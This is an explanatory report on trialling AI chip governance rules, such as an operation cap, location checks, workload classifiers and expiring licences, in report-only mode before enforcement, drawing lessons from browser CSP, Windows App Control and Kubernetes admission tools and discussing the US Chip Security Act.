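# Testing AI Chip Governance Rules in Report-Only Mode Before They Bind

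## What it means to run a chip rule without enforcing it

Report-only mode is a way to test a rule on a computer system before the rule takes effect. The system applies the rule to real work, records what the rule would have stopped, and lets the work go on. Administrators already test security rules this way in web browsers, Windows and Kubernetes, which many companies use to run programs across groups of servers. The method is also called audit mode, dry run, simulate mode or shadow mode, depending on the product.

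The same method could work for rules on AI chips. An accelerator is a chip built for AI computation, such as the graphics processing units (GPUs) used in data centres. Training a large AI model can take thousands of accelerators running for months, and few companies can make them, which is why researchers and legislators have come to see chips as a way to apply policy. Several of their proposals involve a governance rule, which is a machine-checked condition on where an accelerator may run, who may use it, or what it may be used for.

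### Inputs, verdict and enforcement action

A governance rule has three parts. The inputs are whatever the rule depends on, such as a count of operations, a location signal or a licence with an expiry date. The chip uses these inputs to compute a verdict for each case, either allow or block. The enforcement action is what the chip does after a block verdict, such as halting the job, slowing it down or not starting it.

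In report-only mode, a chip evaluates a rule on the same inputs and reaches the same verdict as it would under enforcement, but does not act on that verdict. When the verdict is "block", the chip writes a record, called a would-be block, and lets the job continue as if the verdict had been "allow". A setting called the mode flag controls whether the rule only reports or also enforces. Ideally the flag changes nothing else, so that the trial shows how the rule will behave once it binds. Report-only mode differs from fleet monitoring, in which an operator collects usage logs and analysts later search them for suspicious jobs. Monitoring may be worthwhile, but it teaches the operator little about any particular rule.

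The running example from here on is the operation cap, a rule that halts a workload once 10^26 operations have contributed to it. An operation is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers. If the rule assigns k jobs to a workload, and job i used n_i operations, the total is

N = n_1 + n_2 + … + n_k

and the verdict is "allow" while N is below 10^26 and "block" from then on. With enforcement on, the accelerators stop working on the job at that point. In report-only mode they log the moment and the total, and continue.

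The calculation is trivial, but the inputs are hard to get. An accelerator that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second would need almost 8,000 years to reach the cap alone, but 20,000 of them together would need about 145 days. A single accelerator's counter therefore can't show whether a workload has reached the cap. Checking that requires adding up the counts from many devices and, harder still, determining which jobs belong to the same workload.

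### The hardware that would carry the rule

The most developed public design for such a system is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. Petrie and Aarne (2025) describe its two main components in *Part II* of a three-part series. A guarantee processor monitors the accelerator and checks its activity against the rules. A secure enclosure protects the processor and the accelerator from physical tampering. The rules are software, so their owners can replace them as technology and policy change if enough of the parties named in advance approve the update. Petrie and Aarne's most detailed example is counting operations across many accelerators, so the operation cap is close to what they had in mind.

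Petrie and Aarne's design goals split the same way as the definition above. To gather inputs and reach a verdict, the device needs to run general-purpose logic, see data about the workload, keep accurate time and check rules automatically. Control over the accelerator is a separate goal, which they tie to promises about future use, because a developer can credibly promise not to exceed a limit only if the hardware can enforce that limit. An enclosure meant only to verify what happened has to make tampering evident, but one meant to bind future use should also be able to disable the accelerator permanently before an attacker gets around the rules.

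A device could therefore run the operation cap in report-only mode without being able to halt a job. If it is meant to enforce the cap later, it needs that ability from the start or a way to gain it by update, since otherwise changing the mode flag would not enable enforcement.

FlexHEG remains a proposal. Petrie and Aarne aimed for hardware ready for large-scale deployment by 2027, and compare several approaches. Building the guarantee processor into the accelerator itself gives the best security, but they estimate that such chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day a manufacturer starts work to displace older ones in frontier AI development. Retrofitted parts would arrive sooner. One option is to put the guarantee processor in a modified network interface controller, the component through which an accelerator exchanges data with others, where it could check the traffic without relying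 on the accelerator's internal workings. Changes to firmware (the low-level code that runs the device) or to ordinary software would be quicker still, but would rely on whatever protection existing chips already have.

### Why a chip rule might need a trial

Suppose that forty customers of a cloud provider, one after another, adapt the same openly available model. The original training took 8 × 10^25 operations and each adaptation adds 6 × 10^23, so every finished model stands at 8.06 × 10^25, under the cap of 10^26. Suppose also that the engineers who wrote the rule mistakenly made it count all jobs that start from the same model as a single workload. The pooled total then passes the cap during the thirty-fourth adaptation. With enforcement on, the accelerators halt that job, the six that follow, and any later job that builds on the model. Each of these is a wrongful stop, meaning an enforcement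 action against work the rule was not meant to stop. In report-only mode, all seven jobs finish and are reported as would-be blocks, which gives the engineers a reason to recheck their code.

A bug in a governance rule reaches every accelerator the rule covers, whereas a bug in one customer's program mostly hurts that customer. If the rule ships in a fleet-wide update, the bug reaches the whole fleet at about the same time. Large training jobs are hit harder because their accelerators constantly exchange results, so one halted device can hold up thousands of others.

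Petrie and Aarne's design goals include infrequent false positives in both tamper detection and rule checks. They roughly guess that developers would consider a cost increase of 1 to 2% significant in typical circumstances, or 5% where regulation demands it. If lost accelerator time counts as cost, a faulty rule that idles a fleet for four days in a year accounts for 1.1%. A false alarm would do far more damage if enforcement permanently disables the chip, because the hardware is lost.

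The drawback of report-only mode is that it lets unlawful work run along with lawful work, so the chip will not stop a developer who exceeds the cap during the trial. Whether that is acceptable depends on how likely and how harmful a real violation is in that period, compared with the damage a bad rule could do.

### Chip rules in December 2026

Most chip rules that companies now use or legislators propose rely on reporting rather than blocking. The most prominent is the Chip Security Act, a US bill against smuggling advanced AI chips to China. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*.

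The Chip Security Act's best chance of becoming law is now the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The House passed its version in July by 216 votes to 212 (ExchangeMonitor, *NDAA advances on party lines with nuclear amendments attached*, 2026). *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news report republished by Senator Banks's office, said the same month that the Senate's version included the Chip Security Act and two other bills, on chip sales and chipmaking equipment. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to the addition of all three. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval the negotiators needed, and reports that they could release the final text within days. As of 4 December,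 the Chip Security Act was close to passage but was not law, and its final wording could still change.

*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), offered for the House defence bill on 28 June, would give the Secretary of Commerce one year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered data-centre chips that companies export or move between or within foreign countries. The mechanism would have to allow reliable verification of whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a destination of concern. It need not be on the chip. On-site audits would qualify, as would periodic attestations by a reliable company that all its chips are accounted for. Ping-based location verification would also qualify. In this method, a chip exchanges signals with a trusted server at a known place, and the delay limits how far away the chip can be. The requirements would not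 apply to chips inside the United States.

Under Huizenga's text, a chip keeps running even if its mechanism fails to confirm that it is where it should be, and the failure leads at most to a report. The final regulation "may include" a duty to inform the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, after reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes a clause from the committee's March version that required the regulation to include that duty. People who break the rules face penalties under export-control law.

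Under a separate clause, nothing in the section may be read as directing the Secretary to require mechanisms that could hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing would make a chip stop working outside a permitted area.) On its face, the clause means only that the Act does not oblige the Secretary to require these mechanisms, not that it bans them. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that backs the bill, overstates the clause when it says in *The Chip Security Act* that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches.

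Earlier plans gave blocking a larger role. In 2025 Reuters reported that Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who has designed chips, wanted rules to track chips and prevent unlicensed ones from starting up. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, criticising an earlier version of the Chip Security Act, noted that it would have required the government to assess mechanisms that check a chip's workload, degrade its performance or shut it off. Huizenga's text still provides for later "enhanced" mechanisms and a study of ways to prevent unauthorised use, but it no longer mentions slowdowns or shut-offs as options.

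Even a report-only rule has met resistance. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster, a cosponsor of the Act, told MIT Technology Review in November that when technical safeguards came up in private discussions, Nvidia's representatives responded, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm the account. The account is the recollection of one lawmaker with a stake in the matter, though one well able to follow the engineering. Nvidia has since shifted somewhat in practice. On 30 November it said it would require non-US "neoclouds", cloud companies that specialise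 in renting out AI chips, to use its Fleet Intelligence monitoring software, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026).

Foster's account, if accurate, bears on the claim that these mechanisms are "infeasible" but does not address the claim that they are "untested." A company can be able to build a location check without knowing how often the check would fail for chips that have never moved. A government could find out by requiring companies to install and run the mechanism in report-only mode, with no consequences attached to the results. Companies would still bear the cost of installing it.

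### Rules that report now and will bind later

The location check in Huizenga's text only ever reports. It has no enforcement action on the chip, so its reports are the end result, and each failed check is a lead for an investigator. An operation cap in report-only mode may produce a similar log, but its enforcement action already exists and somebody intends to switch it on. The log is therefore evidence about the rule as well as the jobs. For each job the cap would have blocked, the people in charge have to ask whether halting it would have been right.

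To end a trial of this sort, the operator has to set an observation period and exit criteria. The observation period is the time the rule spends in report-only mode before anyone decides what to do with it. The exit criteria are the conditions, fixed in advance, that determine whether the rule is made binding, changed or dropped. Without them, a rule can stay in report-only mode indefinitely and become, in effect, a permanent reporting rule. Conversely, a reporting rule can be mistaken for a trial. If the Commerce Department later adopted a mechanism that blocks, years of location reports under the Chip Security Act would not amount to a trial of it unless the new mechanism applied the same logic to the same inputs.

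The rest of this report covers rules that report now and will bind later. No company or government has publicly described running an enforcement rule on AI chips in report-only mode and then letting it bind. Huizenga's text provides for an assessment, public consultation and yearly reviews, but not for a trial period on chips in use. The practical experience with this kind of testing comes from ordinary software, where a wrongful stop usually means a broken web page or a program that will not open.

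## How web browsers, Windows and Kubernetes test rules in report-only mode

A browser checks a script before loading it, Windows checks a program before running it, and Kubernetes checks a request before changing what runs on a group of servers. In each system, an administrator can keep the checks on without letting them block anything.

### Content Security Policy in browsers

Most web pages load scripts, images and fonts from several servers. An attacker who slips a script into such a page can steal visitors' data. Content Security Policy (CSP) makes this harder. The site sends a header, a line of instructions for the browser, along with the page. The header lists where resources may come from, and the browser refuses to load anything else. If the developers forget to list a payment provider's script, the browser blocks it too, and customers can't pay.

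A second header lets developers try the list first. Here is a shortened example from MDN's *Content-Security-Policy-Report-Only header*, part of a reference site for web developers:

```
Content-Security-Policy-Report-Only: default-src https:; report-to csp-endpoint
```

The first part allows only resources loaded over an encrypted connection and disallows inline scripts, which are written directly into the page. The second part names the destination for reports, and a separate header gives the destination's address.

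W3C's *Content Security Policy Level 3* (2026), the current draft of the standard, sets out how a browser applies these policies. The browser stores each policy with a mode flag called a "disposition", which is either "enforce" or "report" depending on the header that carried the policy. Policies from both headers go into a single list. Before requesting a resource, the browser compares the request with every policy on the list, using the same procedure for both dispositions. It reports any violation but blocks the resource only if the violated policy is enforced. The browser checks again when the response arrives, and in this second check it reads the disposition only after it has found and reported a violation. A request should therefore get the same verdict under an enforced policy as under a report-only copy of it.

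This is the main part of a report on an inline script, adapted from an MDN example:

```
{
  "type": "csp-violation",
  "age": 53531,
  "body": {
    "disposition": "report",
    "blockedURL": "inline",
    "effectiveDirective": "script-src-elem",
    "originalPolicy": "default-src https:; report-to csp-endpoint",
    "lineNumber": 1441,
    "columnNumber": 59,
    "statusCode": 200
  }
}
```

The full set of fields, as MDN's *CSPViolationReport* lists them, is short enough to give here.

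| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| type | Always "csp-violation" |
| url, documentURL | The page where the violation happened |
| referrer | The page that led to it |
| blockedURL | The address of the resource, or a word such as "inline" |
| effectiveDirective | The part of the policy that the resource violated |
| originalPolicy | The whole policy |
| disposition | Whether the browser enforced the policy or only reported |
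| sourceFile, lineNumber, columnNumber | The place in a script that caused the violation |
| sample | Usually the first 40 characters of an inline script or style |
| statusCode | The status code that the server returned with the page |
| age, user_agent | The report's age in milliseconds and the browser version, in reports sent to a server |

If a page requests a script from a permitted address that redirects to a forbidden one, the report gives the permitted address. W3C chose this to avoid revealing the redirect's destination to the page. A developer may therefore see a permitted address reported as one that would have been blocked.

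A log can also be empty even though pages broke the rules. According to MDN, the header has no effect unless it names a destination for reports. Web Platform DX's *CSP violation reports* dates support for the current reporting method to 2019 in Chrome, March 2025 in Safari and March 2026 in Firefox, so a site that relied on this method alone in 2025 would have received no reports from Firefox users. MDN still advises developers to name a destination in the older format as well. When Cloudflare, which delivers web pages for other sites, uses report-only headers to monitor the resources on a page, it adds them to only a sample of responses, which reduces the number of reports but can miss a script that few visitors load.

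A site can enforce one policy while it tests a stricter one. Suppose it enforces the rule above, which permits any encrypted source, and also sends a report-only policy that permits only the site's own server. A script from a partner's server sent over an encrypted connection passes the enforced policy but fails the stricter one, so the browser loads it and sends a report. If the same script came over an unencrypted connection, it would fail both policies and the browser would block it. Developers can keep tightening the rule this way without dropping the protection they already have.

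In report-only mode, the browser ignores CSP's sandbox directive, which restricts what a page can do, for example by isolating it from other pages of the same site. On the standard's mailing list, Veditz (2014) asked whether a page could violate the directive in any meaningful way. The directive changes the conditions under which the page runs, so the browser has no separate request to allow or block, and nothing to report.

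Safari used to apply the sandbox directive even when it came from a report-only header, which could break a page. Helme described one such case in *Safari doesn't like CSP*. Bates (2016) fixed this in *Changeset 196582* to WebKit, the engine that Safari uses. WebKit now skips the directive in report-only mode and writes a message to the developer console.

### App Control for Business in Windows

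App Control for Business, formerly Windows Defender Application Control, controls which programs, drivers and scripts may run on an organisation's Windows devices. An administrator writes a policy that allows, for example, everything a certain publisher has signed, or a single file identified by its hash, a fingerprint computed from the file's contents. In audit mode, Windows still runs files that the policy doesn't allow, but logs them.

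The mode flag is a numbered option in the policy file. To move from audit to enforcement, the procedure in Microsoft's *Enforce App Control for Business policies* has the administrator copy the audited policy and delete option 3 from the copy. With shorter file names, the central commands are:

```
cp Audit.xml Enforced.xml
Set-CIPolicyIdInfo -FilePath Enforced.xml -PolicyName "Enforced" -ResetPolicyID
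Set-RuleOption -FilePath Enforced.xml -Option 3 -Delete
```

The enforced policy is a copy, so it contains the same allow rules that the organisation has just tested. The second command gives the copy its own identity, so a device can run both policies at once. To tighten the rules over time, an administrator can enforce one version and keep a stricter one in audit mode, as a website can with two CSP headers.

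Windows uses one event number when it blocks a file and a different one when it only reports that it would have blocked it. Microsoft's *Understanding Application Control events* lists both numbers for each main kind of file.

| Kind of file | Event in audit mode | Event under enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Programs, libraries and drivers | 3076 | 3077 |
| Scripts and installers | 8028 | 8029 |
| Packaged apps | 8039 | 8040 |

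For each signature on the file in a 3076 or 3077 event, Windows writes a 3089 event with the details, and a shared identifier links the two events. The 3089 event shows an administrator whether the publisher can be trusted or the file is unsigned. Event 3099 records that the device has loaded a policy and lists the policy's options. It helps administrators interpret a lack of 3076 events, which may mean that the device ran only permitted software or that it never received the policy.

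By default, Windows logs nothing when it allows a program, so an administrator can count would-be blocks (event 3076) but can't work out what share of all program launches they represent. If the count falls from 200 one week to 50 the next, the policy may have improved, or staff may have launched fewer programs because half of them were on holiday.

The script events also don't show what would have happened under enforcement. An 8028 event records that a script failed the App Control policy, but the program that runs the script determines what happens next. PowerShell, Microsoft's own scripting tool, runs a disallowed script with restricted features instead of refusing it. Most scripting tools from other companies don't check scripts with App Control at all.

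Microsoft recommends that administrators first decide which software they trust, write an audit policy and send it to devices. They should then study the events, correct the rules and repeat the process until the remaining events match their expectations. They produce the enforced version only after that, and start again when the organisation's needs change. The log doesn't have to be empty by then, because the policy should still report when employees open a program that the organisation wants to ban.

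Software can do part of the correction. Microsoft's *Use audit events to create App Control policy rules* describes a method that drafts an allow rule for each file in the audit log, provided that the file is still on the disk. Someone then has to delete the rules for software that the organisation doesn't want, because the log includes files the policy would have blocked rightly as well as wrongly. Accepting every draft would approve whatever people happened to run during the observation period. A rule based on the publisher's signature usually keeps working after the program is updated, whereas a rule based on a hash fails as soon as the file changes.

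Microsoft advises administrators to deploy both versions in stages, to one group or "ring" of devices at a time, so that a mistake reaches few people before somebody notices it. For the first ring under enforcement, Microsoft strongly recommends two safety options. One lets a user turn off enforcement for a single startup. The other switches the policy back to audit mode if it blocks a driver that the computer needs to start. Administrators can remove both options once the first ring has run without trouble. These options suit a company laptop, whose user normally doesn't want to defeat the policy, but on an accelerator whose owner wants to exceed the operation cap, either one would let the owner bypass the rule.

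### Admission control in Kubernetes

Kubernetes runs programs in containers, which package a program with the files it needs. People and automated tools send requests to a central server, for instance to start a new program, and a step called admission control checks each request before Kubernetes carries it out. Organisations can apply their own rules at this step with add-ons such as Gatekeeper and Kyverno, or with a feature built into Kubernetes.

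In Gatekeeper, the mode flag is a line in the rule called enforcementAction. Its default value is "deny", which blocks the request. The alternatives are "dryrun", which records the violation and lets the request through, and "warn", which also lets it through but sends a message to whoever made the request. Google Cloud's *Auditing using constraints*, written for a product that uses Gatekeeper, tests a sample rule that every container must run under user number 3333. The main lines are:

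```
kind: K8sPSPAllowedUsers
metadata:
  name: user-must-be-3333
spec:
  enforcementAction: dryrun
  # applies to every pod (a group of containers)
  parameters:
    runAsUser:
      rule: MustRunAs
      ranges:
        - min: 3333
          max: 3333
```

Less than five minutes after Kubernetes accepted the rule, its status showed five violations. One entry, with the fields reordered, reads:

```
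name: gatekeeper-controller-manager-6b665d4c4d-lwnz5
namespace: gatekeeper-system
kind: Pod
message: Container manager is attempting to run as disallowed user 1000
enforcementAction: dryrun
```

This pod is part of Gatekeeper itself. Three of the other four violations came from kube-proxy, which directs network traffic on each server. Under "deny", the running pods would have kept running, but Gatekeeper could have rejected requests to replace them. The mistake might have gone unnoticed until one of the pods stopped, too late for anyone to connect it with the new rule.

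Kyverno's older policies had a setting with the values `Audit` and `Enforce` (Kyverno, *Validate Rules*). Kyverno (2026) has deprecated that type of policy and plans to remove it in version 1.20. In the newer type, the administrator writes `validationActions: [Audit]` to record violations and changes `Audit` to `Deny` to block them.

Kyverno's *Policy Reports* describes a fuller record than Gatekeeper's. Each result is a pass, a fail, a warning, a skip or an error. The passes provide the total that App Control's log lacks, and the "error" result separates violations from cases that Kyverno couldn't evaluate. However, the reports cover only objects that currently exist. Deleting an object also removes its report, so an administrator who checks later won't see any violations by programs that have since been deleted.

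The same design makes it hard to compare violations during a trial with violations after enforcement begins. Under Deny, Kubernetes never creates the offending object, so Kyverno has no object to report on, and administrators have to look for the refusal in metrics and event logs. Google's product also leaves rejected requests out of its audit results. A chart based on these reports could show violations falling sharply on the day enforcement began, even if people were sending as many forbidden requests as before. Gatekeeper's *Handling Constraint Violations* describes an optional setting that logs failures under "deny", "dryrun" and "warn" alike.

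Google's Binary Authorization does a narrower job. It checks container images, the files from which containers start, when someone deploys them. Google Cloud's *Enable dry-run mode* gives the relevant line:

```
enforcementMode: DRYRUN_AUDIT_LOG_ONLY
```

The setting that enforces a rule is `ENFORCED_BLOCK_AND_AUDIT_LOG`. Google Cloud's *View audit logs for GKE*, which covers Google's Kubernetes service, lists separate log messages for four events: the service blocked a deployment, let a violation through because of dry-run mode, allowed a deployment because someone used the emergency override ("breakglass"), or allowed one because the checking system was unavailable. In the last three cases the program runs, but only the dry-run message records that the rule would have blocked it. If the log used one message for all three, a reader could mistake an outage of the checking system for compliance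 with the rule.

An outage can also cause a trial to block real work. Gatekeeper checks Kubernetes requests as a separate service, and by default Kubernetes lets requests through when that service is down, according to Gatekeeper's *Customizing Admission Behavior*. Administrators can instead have Kubernetes reject requests that Gatekeeper can't check. That setting applies to the whole service, so an outage would then block requests even if every rule were in dry-run mode.

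### Silent and visible verdicts

Under "dryrun", the person who sends a request gets the usual reply, with no sign that the request broke a rule. Under "warn", the reply also explains the violation. In Gatekeeper's example, someone starts a container from a source that isn't on the approved list. The warning identifies the rule, the container and the approved source, and the next line confirms that Kubernetes has created the pod. Under "deny", the person gets a similar explanation, but Kubernetes doesn't create the pod. Red Hat's *Simplify Gatekeeper installation and constraint management* (2024) shows one such rejection, in which a missing label produces an error marked "Forbidden" that includes the text of the rule.

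The built-in version's options are Deny, Warn and Audit. Kubernetes' *Validating Admission Policy* explains that an administrator can combine Warn with Audit, so that the verdict is shown to the requester and recorded in the log. Kubernetes doesn't allow Warn together with Deny, because the requester would get the same message twice.

A silent trial measures how people work when the rule doesn't influence them. In a visible trial, people who see a warning can correct their work before the next request. If the number of requests that the rule would have blocked then falls, the administrator learns that users can comply, but no longer knows how much disruption the rule would have caused without notice. Warnings also work only if someone reads them, and many requests to Kubernetes come from automated tools. A tool that checks only whether its request succeeded will ignore the warning.

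Warnings add information that the log lacks, because the people who receive them know what their work is for. For example, the faulty operation cap pools the jobs of forty customers. In a silent trial, an engineer has to work out from the seven would-be blocks that the jobs are unrelated. With visible verdicts, the first customer affected learns that its small job has supposedly reached the cap and is likely to complain at once, which would expose the error sooner. If the engineers fix the rule that day, the other six would-be blocks never occur and the log is shorter.

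A visible verdict helps someone who wants to evade the rule in much the same way. A developer could split a large training run into pieces, watch for the warning and change the split until no warning appears, without losing any work. CSP has a mild form of this problem, because a script on the page can read its reports even though ordinary visitors don't see them.

For a chip rule, it would make sense to log verdicts without telling users at first, so that their reactions don't affect the count, and then to warn them before enforcement begins so that they can object or adapt. This order is an inference from the Kubernetes tools and has no record of use on accelerators. Where evasion is a serious concern, an operator could tell users only that a job would have been halted, not how the rule grouped the jobs, though their complaints would then be less useful.

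### Work that began before the rule

Admission control checks requests, so it misses programs that started before a rule existed. Gatekeeper and Kyverno fill this gap with scans that apply the current rules to objects already in the system. Gatekeeper's documentation for version 3.8 gives a default scan interval of 60 seconds, and Kyverno's *Background Scans* gives one hour. A scan only reports violations and leaves existing objects alone, even when the rule is set to block new requests.

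Scan results can overstate how much disruption a rule will cause. Suppose a group of servers holds 300 programs without a required label, and staff add five more a day. The scan reports 300 violations. But when an administrator sets a new policy to Enforce, Kyverno 1.12 still accepts updates to objects that already broke the rule, so that existing work can continue. It would refuse only about five requests on the first day. Gatekeeper's list of violations can be too short, because by default it includes at most 20 for each rule. Gatekeeper would still report the correct total of 300, but an administrator who counted the listed entries would find 20.

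Scans also lack information that was available when the request was made. Kyverno can't determine who requested an object that already exists, so scanning has to be turned off for rules that depend on the requester's identity. Gatekeeper's scans can't find forbidden deletions because the deleted objects are gone. SUSE's *Audit Scanner*, the documentation for a comparable tool, notes that the tool can't simulate updates because it has no information about what the change would have been.

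Many training runs would already be under way when an operation cap was deployed to the accelerators, and a check at the start of each job would miss them. A scan could find them, but it could determine how many operations they had already performed only if the accelerators had kept count before the cap was deployed. Otherwise, the count would start from zero and let those runs exceed the cap.

### Enforcing in one place first

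All of these systems let administrators enforce a rule on part of the work and keep testing it on the rest. Kubernetes' built-in version separates the parts of a rule most cleanly. One object holds the rule's logic, a second can hold its parameters, such as a limit, and a third, called a binding, specifies where the rule applies and what happens when a request fails it. An administrator could therefore block violations in a test environment and only record them elsewhere, without changing the logic. Gatekeeper can also vary the action by checkpoint. In one of its examples, a new rule blocks bad configurations while developers are still testing them but only warns when the same configurations reach the live system.

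The table compares the five products. A namespace is a named section of a Kubernetes system.

| System | Who evaluates the rule | Who sees the verdict | What the log holds | What the trial does not exercise | How narrowly enforcement can start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSP | The visitor's browser | The site's developers | Violations, marked as enforced or reported | The page without the blocked resource; the sandbox directive | One policy on one page |
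| App Control | Each Windows device | Administrators | Would-be blocks and policy loads, but not allowed programs | Programs with a blocked component; scripts with restricted features | One policy on one ring of devices |
| Gatekeeper | A service alongside Kubernetes | Administrators under "dryrun"; also the requester under "warn" | Violations, with a capped list for each rule | The refusal and any retries | One rule at one checkpoint |
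| Kyverno | A service alongside Kubernetes | Anyone with access to the reports | Passes, failures and errors for objects that still exist | The refusal and any retries | One policy in one namespace |
| Binary Authorization | A Google Cloud service | Anyone with access to the audit log | Dry-run violations, separate from overrides and outages | The refused deployment | One rule within a policy |

The browser's procedure is the best model for accelerators. The chip should compute the verdict with the same code in both modes and read the mode flag only when acting on the verdict. It should record when it loaded the rule and in which mode, count allow verdicts and errors as well as would-be blocks, and keep the same log format once enforcement starts. The operator should store the mode flag separately from the rule's logic so that enforcement can begin on a small group of accelerators. The operator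 should also decide before the trial who will see the verdicts. A likely counterpart to the sandbox directive is a rule that permanently limits an accelerator's speed. Such a rule doesn't allow or block any particular job, so in report-only mode it would have no would-be blocks to record.

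## Choosing which chip rules can be tested this way

Some chip rules, including a permanent speed limit, give a trial nothing to record. A rule can run in report-only mode only if its inputs exist while the work goes ahead and the system can compute a verdict from them without acting on it. A Windows audit policy meets both conditions, because a program has a publisher and a hash whether or not Windows lets it run.

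The accelerator rules that are easiest to test in report-only mode are those that began as claims a device could verify. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, the first part of the flexHEG series, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) distinguish verification, in which a device proves something about its use, from rules that prevent the use. They expect that a device that can check a claim by itself can probably also enforce a rule based on that claim. For example, a device that can verify that a model took fewer than 10^26 operations could also refuse the operation that would break that limit.

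### Counting operations across accelerators

The operation cap needs a count that covers every accelerator whose work could have influenced a result. Petrie and Aarne's four-step method for this uses an "interlock", a flexHEG component on the path data takes into and out of the accelerator.

1. The operator switches each accelerator off and on again, which erases data from earlier work.
2. The interlock gives the new session an ID and sets its operation count to zero.
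3. Whenever the accelerator sends data to another, the interlock attaches its whole log, which lists every session it knows of and the count for each.
4. The receiving interlock adds any sessions that its own log lacks. If a session is in both logs, it keeps the higher count.

The interlock then adds up the counts in its log to get the total for the cap.

Keeping a separate count for each accelerator prevents double counting. Suppose one accelerator performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to a second, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. If each kept only a running total, the first would add the incoming 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. With separate counts, the first records 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for its partner, for a correct total of 3,000. Each entry takes about 30 bytes, so a log covering a million accelerators is roughly 30 megabytes, which is small compared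 with the gigabytes that accelerators normally exchange.

The log also prevents double counting after training. Suppose two of the forty customers in the earlier example merge their adapted models. Adding their totals of 8.06 × 10^25 each gives 1.61 × 10^26 and a block verdict. But both totals include the same original training, so the correct figure is 8 × 10^25 + 2 × (6 × 10^23), or 8.12 × 10^25, which is under the cap. Petrie and Aarne's design avoids this mistake by letting exported data carry a signed certificate with the detailed log.

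The cap passes the test because the interlock needs the same count in either mode and only the halt is optional. But some safeguards around the count interfere with the workload. An interlock that streams data has to send its log before the data, so it adds an allowance for operations still to come. If the accelerator uses up the allowance, the interlock has to stop the stream, even when the workload is far below the cap. In report-only mode, it would be better to let the stream continue and mark the count as possibly too low.

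Data from outside poses a similar problem. A developer could pass off the results of an earlier run as fresh training data and restart the operation count from zero. Petrie and Aarne suggest that an auditor inspect such data, or that the chip accept only data registered, for example, three months earlier. They estimate that with that delay, reaching 10^27 operations through a series of 10^26 runs would take at least 30 months. A trial can check the registration dates and log the data that the chip would have refused, without blocking any of it.

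### Location and type of workload

A location rule separates the verdict from the response just as cleanly. The delay of a ping to a trusted server gives the verdict, and the response is decided separately. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), lists several possible responses. A regulator could disable a chip whose location it can't verify, limit the chip's connections until the owner explains, or send investigators. In report-only mode, the chip would exchange the same signals and log the result.

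Location checks can be tested only if someone runs the servers and the signals can get through. A data centre that keeps its chips off the internet for security could fail every check even if none of its chips had moved. Petrie and colleagues point out that whoever runs the servers could shut down a chip by refusing to answer it. The log should therefore record "wrong place" and "no answer" separately, even if the enforced rule would block both.

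A workload classifier infers what a chip is doing from signs such as power draw and memory use. A rule could use one to prevent training on chips that a company is allowed to use only for inference (running finished models). Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, built a classifier on nine readings that Nvidia GPUs already provide, without measurably slowing them. It separated training from other work with 98.2% accuracy, but mistook 3.06% of the other work for training. At that rate, the rule would wrongly stop about 306 jobs a day on a fleet that runs 10,000 inference jobs daily. A classifier can also use measurements taken outside the chip. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, told training, inference and non-AI work apart with 97% accuracy by measuring the current that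 one GPU drew.

Classifiers have the extra advantage that one trial can test many blocking thresholds, if the log keeps the probabilities. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier computes the probability that a job is training, and the operator chooses the threshold at which the rule blocks the job. Suppose four legitimate jobs score 0.55, 0.62, 0.71 and 0.93. A threshold of 0.5 would block all four, and a threshold of 0.9 would block only one, though it might also miss more real training. Petrie and Aarne suggest running an updated classifier on old usage logs to find violations that the previous one missed. Engineers could use the same logs to find legitimate jobs that the new classifier would block, before they install it on any chip.

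Some of these rules are closer to use than others. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates workload classification as deployable now where operators cooperate, and software-based location checks as near-term. Counting operations on the chip still needs research, although Nvidia's H100 already has counters intended for debugging. The think tank IFP has proposed spending around $30 million over three years to develop flexHEG-style hardware far enough for industry to take over. The first trial on accelerators is therefore more likely to involve a classifier or a location check than the operation cap.

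### Licences that expire

An operating licence is a signed permission that a chip needs to keep working, or to do certain kinds of work. It expires after a set time or, in the version that *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes, after a set amount of computation. The chip then shuts down or slows down, to 1% of its normal performance in a RAND design that Ansari cites. Petrie and colleagues consider expiry the only reliable remote off-switch, because the owner could block any signal telling the chip to stop.

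The verdict is easy to compute. The chip compares the date with the licence's expiry date and, in Petrie and Aarne's design, compares its own rule version with a minimum version named in the licence. But as long as renewals arrive on time, a trial with ordinary licences would log almost nothing but "allow" verdicts, and the operator would learn nothing about late renewals. If a real licence expires, the chip stops, so the trial is no longer report-only.

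The trial therefore has to simulate the expiry. The issuer could give each chip a long-lived licence that keeps it running and a short-lived test licence that affects only the log. If 20,000 accelerators share a training run and one renewal in 1,000 arrives late, twenty chips would report a lapse. If the rule were enforced, those twenty could stall the other 19,980. The simulation may overstate the problem, since operators have little reason to renew a test licence on time when its expiry doesn't stop the chip.

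### Frameworks, clusters and tamper responses

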